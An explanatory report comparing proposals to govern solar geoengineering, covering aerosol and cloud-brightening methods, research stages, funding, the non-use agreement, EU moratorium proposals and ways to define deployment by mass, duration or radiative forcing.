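# Banning research or barring only deployment: the choice for solar geoengineering, and the same choice for AI

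## Solar geoengineering and the stages at which it can be stopped

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Official documents usually call it solar radiation modification, or SRM. It would offset part of the warming caused by carbon dioxide without removing the gas from the air, and only for as long as it continued. Nobody has yet used it on a scale that could change the climate. Governments, scientists and campaigners disagree about how much to forbid. Some would bar only its use, while others would also end outdoor experiments and public funding for research.

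### How the methods would cool the planet

The Earth's temperature stays roughly steady when the planet absorbs as much energy from sunlight as it sends out to space as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases upset this balance by trapping some of the outgoing radiation. Climate scientists call the imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. The rise in carbon dioxide since pre-industrial times accounts for about 2.3 watts per square metre, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. The planet already reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, and reflecting slightly more would push the balance the other way. *One Atmosphere* (2023), a review by nine scientists convened by the UN Environment Programme, estimates that absorbing about 2% less sunlight would offset a doubling of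 carbon dioxide.

Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied method, would use fine particles to reflect sunlight. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide or another material to the stratosphere, which begins at about 8 kilometres near the poles and 20 kilometres in the tropics. There the sulphur dioxide would turn into sulphate particles small enough to scatter sunlight well. Particles at that height last for one to two years, compared with days or weeks lower down, so winds have time to spread them over large regions.

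The UNEP panel estimates that 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The Royal Society cites about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, which comes to roughly 10 million tonnes a year. Heathrow, by comparison, has about 650 take-offs a day. Each tonne would cool less in a larger programme, because at high injection rates the particles grow bigger, scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner.

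The closest natural example is a volcanic eruption. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Royal Society estimates that this cooled the Earth's surface by around 0.3°C at its peak. The UNEP panel gives 0.3 to 0.5°C for the two years after the eruption, and warns that El Niño and other natural swings make the volcano's contribution hard to isolate. Pinatubo is good evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the planet fast. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of decades of injection, since a single pulse fades before the oceans have fully responded, and it reveals little or nothing about how a permanent layer would affect El Niño. Scientists depend on climate models for those questions, and can at least check the models against the eruption.

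Marine cloud brightening would work much lower in the atmosphere. Ships or other platforms would spray fine sea salt into the lowest kilometre or so, where cloud droplets form around such particles. Adding particles makes the droplets smaller and more numerous, so the cloud reflects more light. Ship exhaust already has this effect, leaving bright streaks known as ship tracks across low ocean clouds. The method is far less certain than aerosol injection, and in some conditions extra particles could darken a cloud. One field experiment found that salt sprayed from the sea surface changes particle concentrations at the base of the clouds, but nobody has yet shown an effect on droplet size or brightness. The Royal Society estimates that 1°C of global cooling might take 27,000 sprayers running continuously at 100 litres a minute, and present designs would use far more energy than is practical.

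Cooling the planet on average would not give each region its old climate back. The UNEP panel reports that when models offset all global warming with a uniform layer of particles, the tropics end up too cool and the poles still too warm. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other could disturb the tropical monsoons. Sulphate in the stratosphere would also deplete ozone and could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by a couple of decades. If injections suddenly stopped, rapid warming would follow, an effect called termination shock. Many states and perhaps some private actors could afford the panel's lowest cost estimate, about $20 billion a year for each degree of cooling, and their decision would also affect people who objected.

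Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow a sudden halt to solar geoengineering. It would occur because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, while the particles that mask this warming last only a year or two. The UNEP panel expects the hidden warming to appear within a few years of a sudden halt; the Royal Society says that the climate would come close to its unmasked state in one to two decades. Either would be too fast for many ecosystems if the programme had been masking a lot of warming. A small programme would leave a small shock, and a gradual phase-out would probably avoid most of it. Once a large deployment has run for decades, a rule that simply orders it to stop would itself cause the harm, so a programme can be stopped with much less harm before deployment.

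### From computer model to deployment

Solar geoengineering can be stopped at any of seven stages, counting deployment as the last. Researchers model the effects on computers, test materials in the laboratory and develop equipment. They can also run a small outdoor experiment, an intermediate one, and a test large enough to affect the climate. Deployment is use on a scale and for a duration meant to change the climate. The order is more logical than chronological, since work at several stages is already happening at the same time.

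Modelling is the oldest stage. Indoor research, most of it theory and simulation, goes back more than fifty years. In the main collaboration, the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, modelling groups around the world run the same simulations and compare the results. The UNEP panel notes that the project has no dedicated funding. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council runs a £10 million modelling programme, and a fund called DECIMALS pays for modelling by scientists in developing countries.

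In the laboratory, researchers look for particles with few side effects that could replace sulphate, such as calcium carbonate and titanium dioxide. The British state is a large funder here too, through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's programme Exploring Climate Cooling, worth about £57 million, covers both indoor and outdoor work. A funder that had to give up its outdoor experiments could therefore keep the rest of such a programme.

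Private investors have begun to fund equipment. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company developing stratospheric aerosol injection for profit, has raised $75 million: $15 million in 2023 from Awz Ventures, a firm with ties to defence agencies, and $60 million in 2025. According to SRM360, a website that follows the field, the company also works with university researchers in the United States, Britain, Israel and elsewhere, and pays at least some of them. The hardware for a full programme does not exist. Today's large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where particles stay aloft for less time, though some scientists think engineers could develop the whole system in under ten years. Prototype sprayers for cloud brightening exist on ships.

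A small outdoor experiment releases between a kilogram and a tonne of material, or none, and is designed to study particles, clouds or equipment without detectably affecting the climate. ARIA's programme will support five such experiments, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for British legislators. The Royal Society judges the environmental risk of the experiments so far to be negligible. But the best-known plan, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), was cancelled, even though the eruption of Pinatubo had released billions of times more material than SCoPEx proposed to. In Mexico, small releases by a US company, Make Sunsets, led the government to announce in 2023 that it meant to ban solar geoengineering, including research.

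Intermediate experiments would release up to 1,000 tonnes, about one eight-thousandth of the lowest estimate of the amount needed each year for a degree of cooling. The Royal Society's October 2025 survey of field experiments describes only small ones, so there seem to have been no intermediate experiments.

A test large enough to affect the climate may not be separable from deployment. A researcher who wants to know what injection does to rainfall in a given region has to distinguish the effect from natural variation. The UNEP panel thinks that the regional effects of a gradual programme might show only after a decade, and those of an abrupt one within a few years. A test of that length and scale would already be changing the climate people live in. *Solar Radiation Modification* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2024), the opinion of the European Group on Ethics in Science and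 New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, puts large experiments and deployment into one category for regulation.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a critic of solar geoengineering research that is close to the German Greens, argues in *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) that no outdoor experiment short of full deployment can give complete answers. That looks right for rainfall and regional climate. But a few kilograms of material can help show how particles form, clump and react, and weak knowledge of those processes is one reason the models are uncertain.

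Nobody has moved on to deployment, and no government among the large funders has said it intends to. The British government, which pays for more of the research than any other, says it does not favour deployment and has no plans for it. In 2023 the UNEP panel called large-scale deployment unwarranted, but said its view might change if action on emissions stayed insufficient.

### Money, patents and endorsement

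A rule can also stop the work without forbidding any activity, by removing something the work depends on, most obviously money. Funding has grown a lot recently. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $267 million through 2025, $214 million of it from the last five years. It also counts another $154 million that funders have publicly committed from 2026 onwards.

| Source of money | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 |
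| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropic | $102 million | $101 million |
| Governmental | $87.5 million | about $53 million |
| Commercial | $77.5 million | none known |

About half of the money through 2025 went to research, mostly at universities, and about a fifth to non-profit groups that work on awareness and advocacy. Stardust received 28%. Britain accounts for nearly all future government commitments. The largest philanthropic funders include the Simons Foundation and the Quadrature Climate Foundation, which have each spent or promised $50 million. More than 99% of the money came from countries of the Global North. SRM360 found no evidence that fossil fuel interests provide any of the funding, though people often suspect this.

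These totals come from SRM360's *SRM Funding Tracker*, which calls them a conservative estimate, and some funders have not shared their full figures. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives a higher total for 2007 to 2025, around $340 million, with about $170 million of it from public sources. The two counts nearly agree on private money, at $170 million to $180 million, but the Parliamentary Office's figure for public money is almost twice as high. A rule that ended public funding would therefore have cut off a third of the field's income by SRM360's count and half by the Parliamentary Office's, but it would not have affected Stardust.

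Private funding is harder to stop than public funding. A state can prevent its own agencies from funding solar geoengineering by changing a budget, but to stop a foundation or an investor, it needs a law that binds private funders and must know about the funding. Philanthropic organisations face few disclosure rules, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation complains.

Patents matter most to the commercial part of the field, where investors expect a return. Biller-Andorno and colleagues ask the European Commission to work with the European Patent Organisation so that patents do not help create a market for solar geoengineering in the EU. If Europe gives public grants for such research at all, they want projects on the social, ecological and ethical aspects of solar geoengineering to come before projects on technical feasibility.

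Support from international bodies takes little money and can matter a lot. The modelling project with no budget of its own has a recognised place in climate science because it is endorsed by a programme under the World Climate Research Programme, which the World Meteorological Organization co-sponsors. Governments have disagreed about granting this kind of recognition. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, Switzerland and several other countries proposed an assessment of the technology, but the proposal failed. A new proposal for a scientific assessment also failed to reach consensus in February 2024, when some countries asked for a non-use agreement.

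### Moratorium, ban and the two positions

The drafters of a restriction must also decide how long it lasts. Biller-Andorno and colleagues distinguish two kinds of binding law, moratoriums and bans. A moratorium runs for a set period, from a few months to several years, and the authorities can extend, change or lift it as they learn more. A ban is permanent in the sense that it stays in force until a legislature repeals or replaces it, and breaking it usually brings penalties. Either can be broad or narrow, so a ban might cover only the polar regions, while a moratorium could in principle cover everything, including laboratory research.

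The ethics group asks for a moratorium on large-scale experiments and deployment, first in the EU and then by treaty. The moratorium would end only after solid scientific proof of feasibility, need, safety and security, and a collective decision to go ahead. Producing that proof requires research, so drafters who want to halt research as well would have to choose a different condition for ending the moratorium, such as a political agreement, or choose a ban.

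The non-use agreement, a treaty that a group of academics proposed in January 2022, is meant to stop solar geoengineering early. Its commitments cover public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and institutional support as well as deployment. According to the UNEP panel, opponents of outdoor experiments mainly argue that the experiments make deployment more likely, through decisions that most of the world has no part in.

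The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former senior ministers from around the world, would instead place a moratorium on deployment and on large or hazardous experiments. They would expand research and allow small field experiments. Scientists who favour such experiments argue that governments need the results to find harms before deployment, and to know how to respond if a rogue state or company starts deploying on its own.

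## What each proposal forbids and allows

The non-use agreement is so far only a proposal, with its terms set out on one page of an open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. More than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars launched the letter on 17 January 2022, and the campaign's website now lists more than 590 supporters. The political scientist Frank Biermann and 15 co-authors make the case at greater length in the journal *WIREs Climate Change*. The letter is the better starting point for a drafter, because its five commitments are narrower than the accompanying slogans.

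### A treaty against development

Each government that joined would agree to:

1. stop its national funding agencies from supporting "the development of technologies for solar geoengineering", at home or through international institutions;
2. ban outdoor experiments with these technologies in areas under its jurisdiction;
3. refuse patents on them, and on supporting technology such as refitted aircraft;
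4. not deploy them "if developed by third parties";
5. object when international institutions start to treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

The scope of the first commitment depends heavily on the word "development". The signatories add that the agreement would not prohibit atmospheric or climate research "as such" and would put no broad limits on academic freedom. A government could therefore join and still pay a university to simulate how injected sulphate would shift the monsoon, but not to build the injection nozzle. Much research falls between these cases. Chemists who test calcium carbonate as a substitute for sulphate learn about the stratosphere, but they also help to choose a material to inject. Modellers who compare injection sites are,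 in a sense, designing a deployment. The letter does not define development in a way that would settle such cases, so funding agencies would have to judge each project, and agencies in different countries could easily reach different answers.

The campaign's website labels the first commitment "No public funding", which, taken alone, would also cover the monsoon study. The sentence beneath the label uses the letter's narrower wording, and a treaty lawyer would work from that sentence. Ending all public funding for the field would require a different clause.

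The first commitment also concerns only national funding agencies. No commitment restricts funding from foundations or investors, who supplied between half and two thirds of the field's money through 2025, depending on the count. Other commitments would still reach some privately funded work. The ban on outdoor experiments would apply to companies as well as universities, and the patent clause would take away one of the things investors pay for. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a May 2026 briefing by Gregor Erbach of the European Parliament's research service, reports that the United States granted a patent in December 2025 to Make Sunsets, the company whose releases in Mexico led that country to announce a ban. But a company could still develop particles and aircraft parts indoors with investors' money, and keep the results secret instead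 of patenting them, without its government breaking any of the five commitments.

The ban on outdoor experiments covers releases of any size, whether one kilogram or a thousand tonnes, so nobody would have to measure anything to apply it. But no state has jurisdiction over the high seas, so the ban's wording would not cover a ship spraying salt there unless the drafters also included ships that fly a member's flag.

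Read literally, the fourth commitment covers neither a government that deploys its own system nor a company that deploys from a member's territory. Presumably the signatories assumed that the first three commitments would already have stopped a member from developing its own technology, leaving only technology bought or borrowed from someone else. The website's label, "No deployment", is surely closer to what the campaign wants.

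The fifth commitment doesn't prohibit any experiments or grants, but it may still affect science. The IPCC's 2022 report already contains a section on solar geoengineering, and a member would have to object if the next report presented the technology as a policy option. So a government could fund modelling studies, as the agreement allows, and then oppose the process by which the results normally reach other governments.

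The signatories would consider exceptions for less dangerous methods, such as making local surfaces more reflective. They propose no expiry date and no condition for lifting the restriction. This follows from their view that the risks "can never be fully known" and that no existing body, including the UN General Assembly, UNEP, the climate convention and the Security Council, could control deployment fairly. If they are right, no experimental result could be grounds for lifting the restriction. However, they call the technology ungovernable "in the current context", which leaves open that a different international order might govern it.

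Several public bodies have taken similar positions, according to Erbach. All 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement in July 2025. The Advisory Committee of the UN Human Rights Council recommends a ban on development, use and outdoor experiments. The German Environment Agency wants a legally binding ban on deployment and field experiments. The French Academy of Sciences goes further than the campaign on one point. It opposes research specifically on solar geoengineering methods, on the grounds that it might make the idea seem normal and discourage emissions cuts. Erbach mentions no exception for indoor research.

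### A moratorium on use, with money for research

The proposal to halt use and continue research is older than the non-use agreement. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen brought solar geoengineering to wide attention with an essay in *Climatic Change*. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary alongside it, "Geoengineering: Encouraging Research and Overseeing Implementation". He wanted theoretical and modelling work to proceed like any other science, but he wanted scientists to hold back from large-scale manipulation in the field.

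The US National Academies' 2021 report proposed developing research and the rules for it together, with public engagement, periodic assessments and conditions on outdoor experiments. The Climate Overshoot Commission went further in 2023 by proposing a moratorium on large-scale use alongside research, and called for international talks on governance.

The most detailed proposal for a moratorium that allows research comes from the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven experts who advise the European Commission. In 2023 Frans Timmermans, then a vice-president of the Commission, asked the group how to deal with the risks and opportunities of research and possible deployment. The group answered on 9 December 2024 with five recommendations. Its slides for a public webinar in March 2025 list them point by point, and SRM360's *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM* (2024) quotes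 the opinion's main definitions.

The first recommendation is to treat emissions cuts and adaptation as the highest priority. It restricts nothing, but it matters for the later recommendation on money.

In the second, the advisers ask for an EU-wide moratorium on deployment "as a measure for offsetting climate warming". They argue that there is too little evidence that solar geoengineering would avoid dangerous climate change, and that the deep uncertainties are inconsistent with the EU policy principles of precaution and "do no harm". Because the moratorium depends on the purpose of deployment, it is unclear whether it would cover some local projects. Researchers in Australia, for example, spray sea salt to shade the Great Barrier Reef from heat. A larger programme of that kind would offset warming over one reef, but its operators could say that they were protecting an ecosystem and were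 not trying to change the climate.

The EU would re-evaluate this moratorium every five to ten years. The slides set a schedule for the review but no test that the evidence must pass before the moratorium can end. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning group, told Euronews (2024) that the plan for a review every five years sent "very mixed signals" about whether the advisers really wanted to prevent use. Her complaint has some force, since scheduled reviews give supporters of deployment a regular occasion to argue for it, though without a test they have no guarantee that any evidence would end the moratorium.

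The third recommendation is that the EU negotiate a global system of rules, under UN organisations, for both research and deployment. The EU's position in the talks, as quoted by Climate Home News in 2024, would be "non-deployment of SRM in the foreseeable future". The treaty would exempt limited outdoor research, subject to a permitting process that weighs environmental risk and social, economic and cultural effects. The advisers also want the treaty to deal with military use, and the EU to oppose "cooling credits", which companies such as Make Sunsets sell to customers who want to offset their emissions.

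The non-use letter omits two of these points. It doesn't mention cooling credits, although selling them is currently the only commercial use of the technology. It also doesn't mention detection, while the advisers ask the EU to invest in satellites and other systems that could find undeclared deployment anywhere in the world. Matthias Honegger, who works on climate interventions at the Centre for Future Generations, told SRM360 that an international decision not to use the technology would not be credible without joint monitoring. That applies at least as much to the non-use agreement as to a moratorium, since members of the agreement would have more activities to watch for.

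The advisers disagree with the campaign most clearly in their fourth recommendation. They hold that only further research can reduce the uncertainty about benefits and risks, and that it should receive public funding on top of what governments spend on research into emissions cuts and adaptation. Ethical requirements would apply to every project, publicly or privately funded. On this point their scheme covers more than the non-use letter, which puts no condition on private laboratories. Outdoor projects would follow special guidelines, and a second moratorium would cover large outdoor experiments.

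The advisers define a large experiment by its risk of "significant transboundary effects and harm". The exemption in their proposed treaty is stricter and would allow outdoor research only if it poses no risk of environmental or social harm, local or transboundary. A spraying trial that might damage one fishing ground but could not affect a neighbouring country would therefore fall outside the moratorium without qualifying for the exemption. The treaty would make it illegal, but until there is a treaty the EU's guidelines would have to deal with it. A law that combines both passages should use only one of the tests.

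The fifth recommendation is to reassess the evidence every five to ten years. The advisers suggest that the EU support scientists who take part in intergovernmental assessments, whereas members of a non-use agreement would oppose such assessments by the IPCC. They also recommend citizens' assemblies and better tools for determining whether solar geoengineering caused a change in the climate.

Short summaries of the opinion can be misleading about its scope. ProClim's *Solar radiation modification (Scientific Opinion)*, a page by a Swiss climate science forum, gives the joint recommendations of the advisers and the ethics group in six points. It includes the moratorium on using the technology but omits the moratorium on large experiments and the call for public money. Someone who read only those points would think the opinion recommended a deployment-only moratorium, which leaves research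 alone, but the advisers would also halt some research.

### How the ethics group differs from the advisers

The European Group on Ethics published its opinion together with the advisers', and both groups say the EU should halt deployment and large experiments. The ethics group is stricter than the advisers in several places, and at one point it comes close to the non-use agreement.

Their moratorium covers all experiments and applications that "could have effects beyond the specific locus of intervention". The effects need not be harmful, cross a border or reach any particular size. Read literally, this might cover almost any release into the stratosphere, because winds carry the particles away. The group cannot mean that, since it also says that small outdoor experiments should be vetted, which would be pointless if they were all forbidden. A legal text would need a word like "significant",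 which the advisers use.

The ethics group also wants clear regulation and ethical oversight of modelling and laboratory work aimed at testing or deploying solar geoengineering. Basic research that serves a whole field would be exempt. Reviewers would have to consider a project's effects on society and the environment, and the panels would include ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. The non-use agreement, by contrast, would place no new rules on a privately funded modelling project.

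The two European groups disagree most about money. The advisers want public funding for research, while the ethics group, which also advises the Commission, leaves open whether Europe should fund it at all. The ethics group also wants EU states to prevent research from becoming a lucrative business, except for work on detecting unauthorised deployment. That exception is sensible because states would be the main customers for such work and would need it to enforce any restriction.

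Both proposals would restrict patents, but the non-use agreement would have governments refuse them outright, while the ethics group would only stop them from creating a market. The ethics group would also give future treaty bodies the power to issue penalties, and it asks the international community to regard large-scale deployment as a breach of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The group concedes in a footnote that no article of the treaty explicitly bans solar geoengineering. It relies on the treaty's spirit and its requirements for emissions cuts and cooperation, so this recommendation is better understood as a political position than as a description of existing law.

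The group accepts that its condition for lifting its proposed restriction might one day be met. It says that if large-scale deployment became the only remaining way to limit climate change, broad public participation and international collaboration should guide the decision. The non-use campaign makes no provision for that situation.

Both European groups drew on evidence from SAPEA, a consortium of European academies that reviews research for the Commission and leaves recommendations to the advisers. SAPEA chose the 20 members of its working group partly for their differing attitudes to solar geoengineering. Its evidence review (SAPEA, 2024) lists separate policy options for research, for deployment, and for monitoring, capacity building and tools. A companion review of the ethics literature, which Biller-Andorno and colleagues summarise, divides the subject into four parts: indoor research,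 small outdoor experiments, large experiments together with deployment, and the management of consequences after deployment, including the response to a state that acts alone. The non-use letter does not cover the last of these. Its signatories propose how to prevent deployment but do not discuss what members should do if a non-member starts.

SAPEA's members valued further knowledge. Johannes Quaas, a meteorologist at Leipzig who co-chaired the working group, told Science|Business that scientists "are in favour of knowing more" and called this a no-brainer, a view the French academicians evidently do not share.

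### What the EU has done since

The EU's institutions have adopted the advisers' position on deployment but have been vaguer about experiments. In October 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution that called for an EU-wide moratorium on use and asked the Commission to negotiate global rules based on non-deployment. The resolution also included the advisers' points on detecting undeclared deployment and on keeping research funding separate from funding for emissions cuts and adaptation.

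The Commission has said less. In January 2026 the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, acknowledged environmental, public health and geopolitical risks in answer to a parliamentary question, especially if the technology advances without a clear international governance structure. In April 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, called for a moratorium on deployment, full application of the precautionary principle and close monitoring. It said the EU would keep discussing international arrangements, "including research related aspects".

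Erbach mentions no binding EU moratorium among these steps. The Parliament's resolution and the Council's conclusions put political pressure on the Commission, but neither would stop a company from releasing particles over Europe. Erbach also reports no separate halt on large experiments in either text, although the advisers had asked for one. The Council's phrase about research could lead to permits or to prohibition.

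Meanwhile the EU does fund work on the subject, including Co-CREATE, a project in which researchers and interested groups try to identify the elements of a system for governing research. The European Research Council, also EU-funded, supports GENIE, a project on both solar geoengineering and greenhouse gas removal. The non-use agreement would probably still permit studies of this kind, since they develop no technology. European governments differ more on this than their joint statements suggest. Britain, now outside the EU, funds research on solar geoengineering, while Germany does not.

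### What UNEP's panel and UNEP itself have said

People on both sides cite UNEP, but its two documents differ in status and tone. The 2023 review, *One Atmosphere*, gives only the views of its nine scientists, according to a notice at the front. The 2026 working paper sets out UNEP's own position.

The nine scientists found that nobody had fully assessed large-scale deployment and that it was "not warranted at present". They add that deployment in the near or medium term would be unwise, but they did not call for a moratorium. They suggested a regular international scientific review, an exploration of possible rules for experiments and deployment, a broader system for governing the stratosphere, and a conversation that would include more of the global South. All nine supported the stratospheric system, which would regulate what people put into the upper air for any purpose, including through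 rocket launches.

The UNEP panel proposed no formal rules for indoor research, on grounds of academic freedom. It suggested norms and a voluntary code of conduct, under which researchers would report their work and share data. The European ethics group, by contrast, wants formal oversight of some indoor work.

The panel could not agree on whether to impose rules on small outdoor experiments or on deployment, because its members judged the risks differently. They generally agreed that rules for large-scale deployment would be valuable, so their disagreement there seems to have been about whether to impose them now, when the panel knew of no plans to deploy within the next few years. They were more divided over small experiments. The panel noted that rules might limit a "slippery slope" towards deployment, and that existing national rules cover an experiment's direct environmental effects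 but not questions peculiar to solar geoengineering. It suggested only that governments discuss whether formal rules are necessary. It would be wrong to cite the panel as favouring either a ban on experiments or going ahead without new rules.

The panel also thought that research could lead to a prohibition, though campaigners tend to treat research as a step towards use. The panel wrote that if a rigorous review showed that deployment would do harm, governments could rule it out and rely on emissions cuts and adaptation alone.

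UNEP's May 2026 working paper is titled "Solar Radiation Modification: Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution", according to SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* (2026). Renaud de Richter posted the paper's summary of findings to a geoengineering mailing list two days after publication. According to the summary, the methods' feasibility, effectiveness and safety remain deeply uncertain, and they are not ready for deployment. UNEP says the models rely heavily on idealised assumptions and are poorly equipped to predict real-world outcomes. It calls for a comprehensive assessment of the technology. It says research should be a "limited scientific inquiry", open and accountable, under globally coordinated oversight, and should not draw attention or resources away from emissions cuts and adaptation.

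The summary does not call for a ban or moratorium on anything, and it does not say what makes an inquiry limited. UNEP might mean a small budget, a restriction to indoor work, or research that aims to assess risk and avoids engineering. People have therefore read it in opposite ways. The non-use campaign, in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), welcomed the paper's candour and said its findings aligned well with the campaign's own. David Hawkins, who replied to de Richter on the mailing list, thought the paper pointed to the value of research and the risks of not doing it. Both can find support in the summary, because UNEP is clear about deployment but not about what comes before it.

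### The texts compared by stage

The table compares the main texts. "Forbidden for now" means under a moratorium. "Silent" means the text has no separate position on that stage.

| Text | Indoor research | Small outdoor experiments | Large outdoor experiments | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-use agreement (2022) | Allowed, but no public money for developing technology | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
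| Climate Overshoot Commission (2023) | Allowed | Allowed with conditions | Forbidden for now | Forbidden for now |
| UNEP panel (2023) | Allowed, with voluntary codes | Allowed; panel divided on rules | Silent on a ban | Advised against, not forbidden |
| EU scientific advisers (2024) | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions | Forbidden for now | Forbidden for now |
| EU ethics group (2024) | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions | Forbidden until proof and a collective decision | Forbidden until proof and a collective decision |
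| UNEP summary of findings (2026) | Allowed with conditions | Silent | Silent | Advised against, not forbidden |

The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggests. None of these texts supports deployment today. The non-use campaign, the Overshoot Commission and both European groups would also stop large outdoor experiments, but none of the texts in the table would forbid a university to model the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection. All of them put emissions cuts first. The campaign, the European groups and UNEP worry about mitigation deterrence, in which emissions cuts weaken because another remedy seems to be available.

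The remaining dispute is over small outdoor experiments and publicly funded work on the technology itself. If Britain joined a non-use agreement, the five outdoor experiments planned in its programme would be illegal, and its grants for laboratory work on new particles would probably have to end. Under rules like those the EU advisers propose, the same experiments could go ahead with permits, and the laboratory grants could continue under ethical requirements. The advisers' rules would be stricter than the non-use agreement on research by a commercial developer that stays indoors. They would subject it to ethical requirements, while the agreement would deny the developer patents but not regulate its research.

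The sides also disagree about what would justify ending the restriction. Some scientists and countries take a position between the two and want a moratorium on both testing and deployment until the risks are better understood. In a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, the United Nations (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because some testing may be necessary to understand the risks, but large outdoor tests could cause some of the harm that people fear. The non-use campaign avoids the problem by not promising that better knowledge will end the restriction. The EU's advisers avoid it by keeping small experiments legal, and they accept that someone must decide which experiments are small.

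## Where an experiment becomes deployment

A rule that bars only deployment must define deployment, and its drafter can do this by size, time or purpose. Size can mean the mass of material released, the radiative forcing it causes, whether anyone can detect an effect, or the harm it might do in other countries. Each of these tests misses something, and an operator who wants to avoid the ban can get around each one.

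### What a release of a given size would do

The tests are easier to compare with a rough estimate of how much each tonne of sulphur dioxide cools the planet. The UNEP panel estimates that 8 to 16 million tonnes a year would cool the Earth by 1°C, and the calculation here assumes that cooling is proportional to mass. It converts cooling to forcing using the climate model in *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011), in which a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3°C. One degree then corresponds to about 1.2 watts per square metre, and a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year to about 0.1. The calculation also takes 0.1°C as a typical natural change in the global average temperature from one year to the next.

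| Sulphur dioxide released each year | Forcing (W/m²) | Cooling | Share of a typical year-to-year change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kilogram | 10⁻¹⁰ | about a ten-billionth of a degree | a billionth |
| 1 tonne | 10⁻⁷ | about a ten-millionth of a degree | a millionth |
| 1,000 tonnes | 10⁻⁴ | about a ten-thousandth of a degree | a thousandth |
| 1 megatonne | 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.12°C | about the same size |

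The cooling figures apply to a release repeated every year until the climate has adjusted, so a single release would cool less. Pinatubo released 15 megatonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by 0.3°C. Scaling that down in proportion gives 0.02°C for one megatonne, a fifth of a typical year-to-year change. Two later eruptions fit this estimate. Kasatochi released 1.5 megatonnes in 2008 and Sarychev about 2 megatonnes in 2009, and scientists could not distinguish either eruption's effect on the climate from ordinary variation.

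The shakiest assumption is that cooling is proportional to the amount released, since a small programme would cool somewhat more per tonne than the table shows. Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on solar geoengineering, estimates that a 10-tonne release would cool the planet by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree. That is roughly ten times the figure from simple scaling, but 10,000 times smaller than a typical year-to-year change. The forcing figures are also approximate, and would be higher, perhaps by a third, if calculated with a model that warmed less for the same forcing.

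### Mass and duration

Mass is the simplest test. The ranges given by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, up to one tonne for small experiments and up to 1,000 tonnes for intermediate ones, could serve as limits. An inspector can check compliance from purchase records and flight logs without running a climate model, and an experimenter can tell in advance whether a plan is within the limit.

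An operator could get round a mass limit by splitting a release into smaller ones. In the Royal Society's illustration of a full programme, each flight carries only 15 tonnes, so a limit of 1,000 tonnes per release would permit full deployment. The limit has to apply to a year's total, and each state has to add up the releases of everyone under its control. States would also have to add their totals together, or ten countries could each stay just below the limit and together release nearly ten times as much.

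A mass limit would also restrict some methods more than others. Marine cloud brightening needs far more material than stratospheric injection for the same effect. At 100 litres of seawater a minute, one of the Royal Society's sprayers would pass a one-tonne limit in about ten minutes. Even if the rule counted only the salt, the sprayer would reach the limit within five hours. Conversely, an operator using a particle that reflected light better than sulphate could get more cooling from each permitted tonne. A law would need a separate limit for each material and height, and somebody would have to update the list.

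Duration matters because lasting cooling requires continued injection. The UNEP panel's marker for deployment is a few megatonnes a year for two or more decades. This describes a full programme fairly but would make a poor legal threshold, because nobody can tell in the first year whether a programme will last for twenty. A regulator would have to rely on the operator's stated plans or wait until a sudden halt had become dangerous. An operator could also stay below the threshold by running a series of five-year experiments separated by pauses. A legal threshold based on duration should therefore count all the years of injection within a longer period, whoever does the injecting.

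The work might start small. In slides for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, Wake Smith (2025) imagines Chile and New Zealand hosting trials together, and expects that such experiments might grow larger and spread to more places. Each expansion could look modest compared with the one before it, which is a reason to set an upper limit before the first trial.

### Radiative forcing

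Forcing measures every method on the same scale, whether the material is sulphate, sea salt or something not yet invented. Edward Parson, a specialist in environmental law, and David Keith, a physicist who was then planning his own stratospheric experiment, proposed two forcing thresholds in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013). Both are averaged over the globe and a year. Above about 10⁻² (0.01) watts per square metre there would be a moratorium, with scientists pledging not to carry out interventions of that size and governments pledging not to conduct, fund or allow them. Below about 10⁻⁶ (one millionth) watts per square metre, research could proceed if the scientists announced it in a public register, disclosed the results in full and followed a common set of environmental rules wherever they worked.

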